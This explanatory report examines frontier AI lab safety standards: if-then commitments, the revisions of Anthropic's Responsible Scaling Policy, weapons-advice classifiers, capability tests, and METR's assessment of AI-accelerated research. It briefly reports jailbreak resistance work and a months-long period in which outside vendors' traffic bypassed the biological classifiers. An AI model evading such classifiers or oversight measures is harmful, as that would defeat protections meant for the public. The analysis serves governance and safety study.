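# Safety standards for frontier AI labs: what makes them feasible, how labs coordinate on them, and whether early research shapes practice

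## What is a safety standard for a frontier AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A safety standard for such a lab is a published set of requirements for reducing harm from AI. It can come from the lab itself, an industry body, a nonprofit, a standards organisation or a government. The definition covers only published requirements because outsiders can check whether a lab meets them and criticise it if it doesn't.

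Safety standards for frontier AI labs are recent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first company policy to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so. By then the European Union also had a code of practice for general-purpose models, and California had a statute on frontier developers. Proposals for standards came earlier. The governance researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung were urging people worried about advanced AI to invest in standard-setting while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Whether such early work helps depends on what labs are able to do, what their competitors do, and whether anyone later uses the work.

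### One requirement written out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, set out a single requirement at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Broken into parts, it runs roughly like this:

- The dangerous capability: the model can coach a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, so well that the person has a substantial chance (10% or more, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.
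- The test: evaluators give the model tasks that are easier than the real one, such as expert-level questions in chemistry and biology.
- The result that triggers action: the model does well enough that it may be near the dangerous capability.
- The required safeguards: the lab offers the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined user who wants such advice, and it stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where a terrorist group is highly unlikely to get them.
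- The fallback: a lab that cannot do these things does not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can.

Testing for a dangerous capability is difficult. The ideal experiment would give novices equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and see who built a weapon, but nobody can run it. A lab can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar handling problems, though this takes time and money. It can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. Most evaluations in 2024 were quick question tests, which are informative mainly when a model fails. A model that fails a task easier than the real one probably lacks the capability, provided the evaluators tried hard enough to get its best performance, but one that passes may only have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky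 therefore has the safeguards start early, as a buffer, before anyone has shown that the model has the capability.

Companies word their thresholds more loosely than Karnofsky does. In the passages that METR collected, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful" help to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". None of these passages contains a number, so the result depends heavily on who interprets the tests and decides what counts as meaningful. Karnofsky's 10% is only a suggestion, and he doesn't specify how much damage is catastrophic.

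### Who writes standards, and with what force

| Kind of standard | Usual author | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The lab | Voluntary; the lab can rewrite it | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| Industry best practice | Safety staff at several companies, informally | Custom and peer opinion | Having a dedicated team attack a model's safeguards before release |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards organisation | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Standards from the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI |
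| Code of practice | A public process tied to a law | Applies to companies that sign | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Statute | A legislature | Binding | California's Senate Bill 53 |

A rule can move down this table over time. In the usual American route, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it, experts at different firms converge on a practice, a private organisation turns it into a formal standard through a procedure with open participation and a right of appeal, and lawmakers then cite that standard. In the EU, the law often comes first, in general terms, and standards organisations fill in the detail. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that this is the best way to regulate a technology. Industry employees are heavily represented in the standards organisations, the procedure is slow, and a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

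Someone who wrote an earlier report on AI standards gave another reason, in a comment on that essay, why the route suits frontier labs badly. Formal standards mostly spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else and rarely change what the leaders do, but a standard for frontier labs has to change what the leaders do. That may be part of why the labs' own frameworks arrived before any formal standard for severe risks.

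A safety standard can also have legal force even when the company chooses its own thresholds. The EU code requires its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The California statute requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds. In the passages METR quotes, neither text fixes where a threshold should lie.

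### Process, outcome and condition

Rules also differ in what they govern. A process rule requires a lab to do something, such as run an evaluation before release, publish a framework, or let an outside team attack its safeguards. An auditor can check compliance fairly easily, but a lab can do everything required and still release something dangerous. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted process rules to forbid labs from inferring safety from a completed checklist.

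An outcome rule requires a result and leaves the method to the lab, for example "A determined user reliably fails to get weapons advice." It tracks the danger more closely than a rule that prescribes a method, but it requires a way to measure success, and for many AI risks nobody yet knows how to do that. The LessWrong essay *Safety Standards* addresses this by putting the burden on the lab, which must not do x until y, where y can be a safety argument that the lab makes and auditors only have to examine.

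A conditional commitment, also called an if-then commitment, ties safeguards to a capability: if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky's example has this form. Such commitments are attractive partly for political reasons, because people can agree to one without first settling when, or whether, the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can accept the rule because the safeguards will be in place soon, and someone who expects it never to arrive can accept the rule because it will require little more than some testing.

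If-then commitments have weaknesses. A company can name the conditions without committing to a specific response to each. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, listed capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. A burdensome response also gives a lab a reason not to find that the condition has been met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this incentive was among the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks.

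### Karnofsky's model of May 2023

In May 2023, while commissioning case studies of standards in other industries, Karnofsky explained how a voluntary standard could bring about change. He had a stake in the matter because his wife was president of Anthropic, a connection he has disclosed repeatedly. His account has five steps.

1. Someone publishes a standard. It might be a government agency, an independent nonprofit or an industry association. The standard might tell companies to test for a dangerous ability by a stated method and to hold back deployment until certain safeguards exist, or it might only require them to assess risks and disclose them.
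2. Labs announce that they will follow it.
3. Backing out becomes costly, because a lab that has made a public promise looks worse for dropping it than a lab that never made one.
4. The authors revise the standard as knowledge improves, and enforcement becomes stricter.
5. Governments build national, and perhaps international, regulation on what the labs already do.

Most of the argument depends on step 2, for which Karnofsky listed several motives. A lab's leaders may think the rules are right on the merits and want that known. They may want good publicity, or a better defence if someone sues. Important employees, customers or investors may prefer a company that complies. A lab may hope that its rivals will follow, so that it can worry less about a competitor releasing whatever it holds back. And if its leaders think regulation is coming anyway, they have an interest in making the law resemble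 rules they can accept. A lab that believes in the rules gains nothing until it follows them, but one that wants publicity gets most of it on the day of the announcement.

Karnofsky soon changed his mind about step 1. In a July 2023 interview, published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that the details had turned out harder than he expected. One draft idea was that a lab whose model showed early signs of danger should not build a bigger one. But a model can also improve through better algorithms, tools, prompting or further training, so it is unclear what counts as "bigger" or when a lab must test again. He concluded that "we're not ready for a really prescriptive standard" and that companies might have to begin by proposing their own tests. The labs therefore wrote the first standards, while outsiders supplied the idea and the criticism.

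Step 3 is weaker than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of Anthropic's rewrite, Karnofsky says that the plan never needed ironclad promises, only the embarrassment of falling short in public. Anthropic did face some embarrassment, but this did not stop it from rewriting the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the rewrite as a question of trust and asked how far the company had broken its promises. Step 4, revision, has happened repeatedly, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. The 2023 model assumed that revisions would keep a standard at least as protective as before, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this.

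Karnofsky later offered a rough timetable for step 5 in the Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024. Voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation could draw on proven practices in "two or so years". He expected governments to borrow these practices because they generally prefer to copy a framework that already works and hire the people who run it.

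### Protectiveness and feasibility

Karnofsky's model works only if the standard is compelling, and he gave two tests for that. The first is protectiveness, or how much the standard would reduce risk if labs followed it. The second is practicality, or whether a company could comply without compromising its business more than is clearly necessary to reduce the risk. This report uses a slightly different test, feasibility, which is whether a lab can meet the standard with available techniques, in the time it has, and without more harm to its business than it will accept. If a two-year halt were clearly necessary, a standard requiring it could pass Karnofsky's practicality test as he worded it, even though labs might all refuse to adopt it.

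The tests are hard to pass together because the provisions that reduce risk most tend to be the ones that restrict a lab most. A strict standard, for example, might have an outside body audit the lab every quarter and forbid training runs above a certain size unless the lab shows strong evidence of safety. Labs would much rather sign a mild standard, under which they audit themselves by methods they choose and report anything dangerous to an outside body.

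A crude way to compare standards is to multiply the chance of adoption, *p*, by the reduction in risk if adopted, *r*. With invented numbers, a strict standard that would halve a risk but has a 10% chance of adoption scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A mild one that would cut the risk by 10% and has an 80% chance of adoption scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so it is better on this measure. But the calculation leaves out how standards affect one another. A lab that has signed the mild standard may face less pressure to sign the strict one, and where several groups offer competing standards, labs can pick the least demanding. Drafting strict standards that nobody will adopt today may still be worthwhile, since *p* can jump after an accident or a convincing demonstration of danger.

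The two tests don't always conflict. A lab has selfish reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, so some security rules score well on both. Research can also make a safeguard cheaper. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that a lab can help by developing measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. If that works, an infeasible requirement can become feasible without any change to its text.

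### Writing rules for things that do not exist

Standards research proposes or analyses safety standards. It is abstract when the model, test or safeguard it refers to does not exist yet. Karnofsky's 2024 weapons example was abstract in all three ways. He thought the best models of the time probably lacked the capability. The decisive test was impossible to run, and the substitute tests were immature. Making models reliably resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) was an open research problem.

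The argument for doing such work anyway is that if a dangerous capability could appear within months while strong security takes years to build, a lab that waits for the capability before planning the security will be late. Some preparation is also useful even if the lab guesses wrong about the threat, because protecting model weights helps against many kinds of misuse. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argued that a standards organisation suited to advanced AI would take several years to set up, so nobody should expect to add one after researchers have found the safety techniques.

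In May 2025, as its models approached one of these imagined lines, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the weapons risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a randomised controlled trial. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross. The safeguards could be built and the capability was near enough to worry about, but the standard, as first imagined, assumed that a test would give a clear answer.

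This raises two doubts about this kind of research. The first is that people who write standards from outside may ignore constraints that anyone inside a lab would know about. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said that labs know far more about their models than an outside auditor does, and keep many versions with features that are hard to share all at once. A rule that refers simply to "the model" is therefore wrong from the start. The second doubt is that nobody will use the work when it is needed, because the technology has changed or the people in charge have never read it. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly feared that policymakers would overlook good safety practices that nobody had refined and legitimated in time.

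These doubts are separate, because a legislature can impose an ill-informed draft and labs can leave a well-informed one unused. Use is also hard to trace, because the same people work both inside and outside the labs. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of company scaling policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year after the company adopted it, and then led the 2026 rewrite as an employee. It is difficult to say how much of his influence came from anything he published and how much from his direct involvement.

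## What makes a standard feasible for a lab to adopt?

The best-documented attempt to run a frontier lab under a safety standard is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force since September 2023. Some of its requirements became working safeguards. The company still could not meet others in February 2026, when it stopped promising to meet them on its own. Five conditions account for most of the difference: a technique that works, a cost the lab can bear, enough time, a measurable trigger, and a person inside the lab who is responsible for the work. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic or from Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, so it is better evidence of what the company found difficult than of whether it tried hard enough.

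### Classifiers against weapons advice

In the RSP, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not tell which safeguards would suit models several generations away. The ASL-3 deployment standard aims mainly to stop people with limited resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons, and its security standard aims to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" and that it had implemented it alone, at reasonable cost to its operations, though it gave no figure for that cost.

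The main deployment technique is a pair of classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. The input classifier checks what the user types. The output classifier updates a score for the main model's answer as it is being written, so the system can stop a dangerous answer partway. A jailbreak that works on the main model still has to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which is still in its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), added further safeguards to this pair. A cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would patch new jailbreaks quickly, and vetted customers could get looser settings. Anthropic published the plan 13 months after the first RSP and seven months before activation, so it had time to build what it had promised.

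Building the classifiers was mostly a research problem, but using them to protect a commercial product required work from many departments. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the production systems, keep them fast and cheap to run, and rework those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled customer complaints and decided who deserved an exemption. The company also had to get partners that serve its models on other platforms to run the same classifiers.

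Many of the complaints were about false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier blocks. A vaccine researcher who keeps getting refusals may ask for an exemption, which someone has to vet, or move to a competitor. Loosening the classifier reduces the complaints but lets more of the dangerous requests through. The burden of this safeguard therefore depends heavily on how accurate the classifiers are.

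Someone also had to settle disputes between departments with other priorities. Anthropic gave that job to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who met regularly with the teams involved. Karnofsky, who advised this officer, thinks that otherwise some teams would have prioritized jailbreak resistance and others would not, and the result would have been weak. He also credits a May 2025 report on the safeguards, which Anthropic wrote for its board and the public. Since then, colleagues who want to change how a classifier works have had to consider how they would explain the change in the report's next update.

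This is one insider's judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and he is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers for bioweapons content. Anthropic counts this as a success for its example, but labs might have built classifiers without an RSP.

According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, a Spanish-language news article on one of Anthropic's risk reports, some traffic from outside vendors bypassed the company's biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The vendors were collecting human ratings of the models from about 50,000 people, in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later rescanned the exchanges, flagged 1,197 potentially worrying conversations, and found no clear case of significant help towards a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk, because a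 safeguard it had thought was active had been off for months. Anthropic had shown it could run the classifiers on its main products, but it had not kept track of every other route to its models.

### How secure is secure enough?

The record on security is more mixed. The ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to expand its security work and concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. Model weights are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems makes them slow to steal and gives defenders time to notice. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable but debatable bet.

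Anthropic staff disagreed about whether the ASL-3 standard required protecting the weights from theft by technically skilled employees with authorised access to them. Anthropic settled the matter in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

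The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains this change. The weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is more likely to make that possible than theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out anyway. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic met the security standard partly by building new defences and partly by narrowing the standard just as it came into force.

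Neither reading of the standard made a good target. Karnofsky thinks that the stricter one, stopping skilled insiders, was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the looser one even without the limits on outgoing data. Even a feasible standard can do harm if it directs scarce staff to the wrong work. Karnofsky worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from routine security, the many small improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

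### Tests that could not settle the question

An if-then commitment needs a test that shows when its condition has been met. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to test its models at least every three months and leave a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. The company found that it could not predict capabilities well enough to set such a buffer with confidence, and that the three-month schedule led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer, extended the interval to six months, and replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

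That argument became difficult to make in biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, which are informative mainly when a model fails. The company therefore cannot show whether the risk is low or high, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

A physical experiment should narrow this zone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. Only four or five people in each group completed the sequence, and the difference was not statistically significant.

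But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate. The results are too uncertain for companies or campaigners to use as proof that the models were safe or dangerous.

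Anthropic says it supported an extensive "wet-lab" trial (one with real laboratory work) whose results were ambiguous. Karnofsky mentions a randomised trial whose results he described as forthcoming in February 2026. Neither names the trial in question. Hong and colleagues' trial fits both descriptions, but that does not establish that all three are the same trial.

Anthropic says that studies like this trial generally take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial tested help from mid-2025 models, and by February 2026 the company had already released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A lab could run smaller, faster trials, but their margins of error would be even wider.

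Anthropic responded to the ambiguity in 2025 by activating its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could do this because the safeguards were nearly ready and the burden was manageable. A lab can tolerate a vague trigger when the response is a small burden, because it loses little if it acts early and turns out to be wrong. If the response might stop its main work for years, the lab will want proof that the threshold has been crossed, which the tests cannot provide.

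### Why ASL-4 and ASL-5 seemed out of reach

The next thresholds would have required a response of that kind. Anthropic had never written out ASL-4 and ASL-5 in full, but people generally understood them to include protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making models resist jailbreaks by those attackers. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. RAND's researchers had already judged the strictest security of this kind impossible at the time, even leaving aside how fast a company could install it.

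Karnofsky saw only two ways to get there in two years. Anthropic could pause development, perhaps for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings. He thought neither would be wise while competitors carried on. Planning for ASL-4 also lacked the urgency that had driven ASL-3. The teams could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security step by step and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

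This affected how the company judged its own models. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, which Karnofsky thought would bring little public benefit. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. There is little public evidence to test this against, but Anthropic's log for February 2026 shows how much room for judgement there was. The company determined that Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

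Anthropic could have removed the conflict by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it would be easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### The rewrite of February 2026

The old RSP combined an account of what would make AI safe with a list of what one company would do, whatever its competitors did. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), these became two columns of a table, one headed as the company's plan and the other as recommendations for the whole industry. The main differences from version 2.2 are these:

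| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot build the safeguards it thinks necessary | It does not train or deploy the model, unless an escape clause applies | It may go ahead, and must explain why the benefits justify the risk |
| Weapons safeguards already in place | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state attackers | A requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
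| Automated AI research | Two thresholds: doing an entry-level researcher's whole job, and dramatic acceleration of progress | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Reports tied to thresholds and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

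The first row is the most controversial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment to hold back catastrophically dangerous models until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The commitment had always had an exception, though most readers took it as a promise to pause if necessary. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to act.

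Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay models that cross the threshold for automated research in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor has shown to be affordable, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. It has not promised to wait in the situation that worries it most, where a rival is close behind and less careful.

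The Roadmap is meant to keep up the pressure that Anthropic thinks worked for ASL-3. Its goals are public, and the company grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in the weapons classifiers that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had originally expressed only moderate confidence in meeting it, so it was a real research target. Another goal was merely to launch ambitious security projects. The company reported that it had done so by 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and then set more detailed goals for the projects. A lab that sets its own goals can meet many of them by choosing easy ones, so each goal has to be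 judged separately.

A Risk Report explains what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It covers the models the company sells and some it uses only internally. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report if the company judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high risk on the world and goes ahead partly because others would impose that risk anyway. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out a lot.

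Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and the latest version available is from July 2026. One revision allowed the trust to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Another reduced the group of employees entitled to a fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. The first change added oversight and the second reduced it, so the frequent revisions have not steadily weakened the policy.

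### The research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic struggled more with the threshold for automated AI research than with any other, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024, split it into two in March 2025 and merged the two in February 2026. That April, it specified that "double the rate of progress" meant progress in the overall capability of AI, not in the output of its researchers. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down enough to leave the overall rate unchanged.

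METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling, which is close to METR's estimate, but the interval extends well to both sides of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

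Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling. But the stricter duties, including the promises to delay, apply to a model that has met the threshold, and Anthropic had not classified Mythos 5.2 as such a model.

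This episode supports one of Karnofsky's arguments, that a company would find it easier to be honest about a threshold if crossing it no longer meant stopping work. Anthropic did announce that it had crossed one, though the new policy may not have been the reason. METR had just published its findings, and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble if it leaves out a known risk. The rewrite also removed a requirement that would have applied here. The 2026 threshold is based on the earlier one for dramatic acceleration, which under the old policy would have called for the safeguards that Karnofsky considered unattainable. On the usual reading, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its escape clause less than nine months after version 3.0 appeared.

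According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company had also said before that filing that it might revise the RSP to keep humans in control of frontier model development, since it did not expect to be able to hand that work over to Claude safely.

### Does a standard bind a lab that can rewrite it?

Critics of the rewrite object that a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, because the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including very aggressive biological filtering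 and the delay of a model called Mythos. These actions are evidence of good intentions, but they don't answer the objection, which is about what would hold the company to its word if its intentions changed or its finances worsened.

Karnofsky replies that the company's public commitment to a goal, and its leaders' support for it, gave the policy more force than the threat of a pause did. Everyone at Anthropic knew about both, so people resisted anything that endangered the goal. He concedes that embarrassment and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models, but he thinks they are still a strong one, and that more specific and realistic goals add some motivation. He also denies that the policy is easy to revise, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

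Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise helps only if it was based on a correct forecast of the circumstances. If the forecast was wrong, staff will follow the letter of a rule they consider pointless, or managers will turn against safety rules in general. A pause could also fail as a warning. If a company stops because it can no longer show that its models are safe, but cannot show that they are dangerous either, outsiders may conclude that it is raising a false alarm, and competitors will use the time to catch up. Karnofsky accepts that a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough to commit to it now.

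The argument about motivation is plausible for safeguards that a lab can build at moderate cost, though ASL-3 is an imperfect example because Anthropic built it while the promise to pause was still in place. The argument is weaker where safety and revenue conflict directly, because embarrassment has not yet been tested as a motive against such a large loss of revenue. The year of delay shows that the old text constrained Anthropic somewhat, but the company's own executives and board could always loosen it. If a promise is meant to protect the public from a lab changing its mind, someone outside the lab has to be able to enforce it or at least see what the lab is doing.

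Outsiders can see more of what happens inside labs than they used to, within limits. METR examined unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted much of what METR found. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR about some of the most important evidence.

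Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and actually pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency, which they thought was the best option. They think other labs may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports, and that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A report admitting to a high risk would alarm people less than a company halting its work.

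They also point to easy commitments that Anthropic did not make. It could have guaranteed a minimum level of staff or funding for the Roadmap's safety goals, or required its board to approve every model above a certain capability. Neither commitment depends on an uncertain test or a security technique that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic could keep both whatever its competitors did.

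## What do people writing standards outside the labs not know?

Williams and Freund could propose guaranteed safety funding and a board vote without knowing much about how Anthropic runs. Technical requirements are harder to write from outside because the author has to guess what they would cost, whether a lab's systems allow them, and whether its staff have time to carry them out. A bad guess can produce a rule that labs refuse, or one that they follow without becoming any safer.

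In a report on protecting model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) acknowledges that labs have a lot of information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". A lab cannot responsibly publish a full account of its defences, because thieves would read it too. Other knowledge is hard to communicate effectively because it is tacit. An engineer who has kept a system running for years may know which change will break it, but could not write down everything behind that judgement. People writing standards also lack some information because the labs do not have it either.

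The table lists six things that an outside author usually does not know. The mistakes in it are invented, though several have real counterparts.

| What the author lacks | A mistake this can cause | Why it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving costs: what an answer costs the lab, and how much another check would add | Requiring a second large model to read every answer, which only the richest lab can afford | Secret |
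| Security architecture: where the weights are and who can reach them | Limiting access to 20 people when hundreds need it for their daily work | Secret, partly tacit |
| Release schedules | Requiring a six-month trial of a model that the lab will replace in three | Secret, and often undecided |
| Internal use of models | Requiring tests "before release" when staff have already used the model for months | Secret |
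| Unpublished test results | Setting a threshold that an existing model has already passed | Secret, and the lab may not know what the results mean |
| Staff capacity | Setting a deadline that the security team can meet only by dropping more useful work | Mostly tacit |

People writing standards need more precise cost estimates for some rules than for others. RAND estimated from outside the labs that running a stolen model would cost under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The lack of inside data hardly mattered for RAND's purpose, because training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million and a thief would still save a lot of money if the running cost were ten times higher. But someone who wants every lab to run classifiers needs to know whether they add 1% or 30% to the cost of an answer, so an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is no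 help.

People outside the labs can easily get security architecture wrong. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the co-lead of a task force on AI security said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though this would probably become rarer. Someone who assumed that weights never left the data centre would write a standard that didn't cover those machines.

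Labs can misjudge their own capacity too. According to Karnofsky's interview with 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has said publicly that its security team asked for more staff immediately after the company adopted its RSP, because the team could not otherwise meet the policy's requirements. The team got the extra staff, but an outsider would have had even less chance of predicting the shortfall and no power to fix it.

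Tacit knowledge is hard for both thieves and standards writers to obtain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, which are spread across code, messages, experiments and people's heads. Labs therefore can't protect them by locking up a single file, and outsiders can't get them by asking for one. But a brief conversation can reveal some of them, so an outside standards writer may learn more from an hour with the right engineer than from a large set of documents.

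Access does not help outsiders with questions that nobody can answer. Most of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 agreed that they were very unsure how feasible AI-specific attacks were, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Anthropic's biology tests in 2025 left similar uncertainty, which an outsider who had seen every result would have shared.

### How RAND gathered its evidence

RAND tried to supply some of the missing information about security by interviewing 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had worked at such companies. The others were six information security specialists from national security agencies, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

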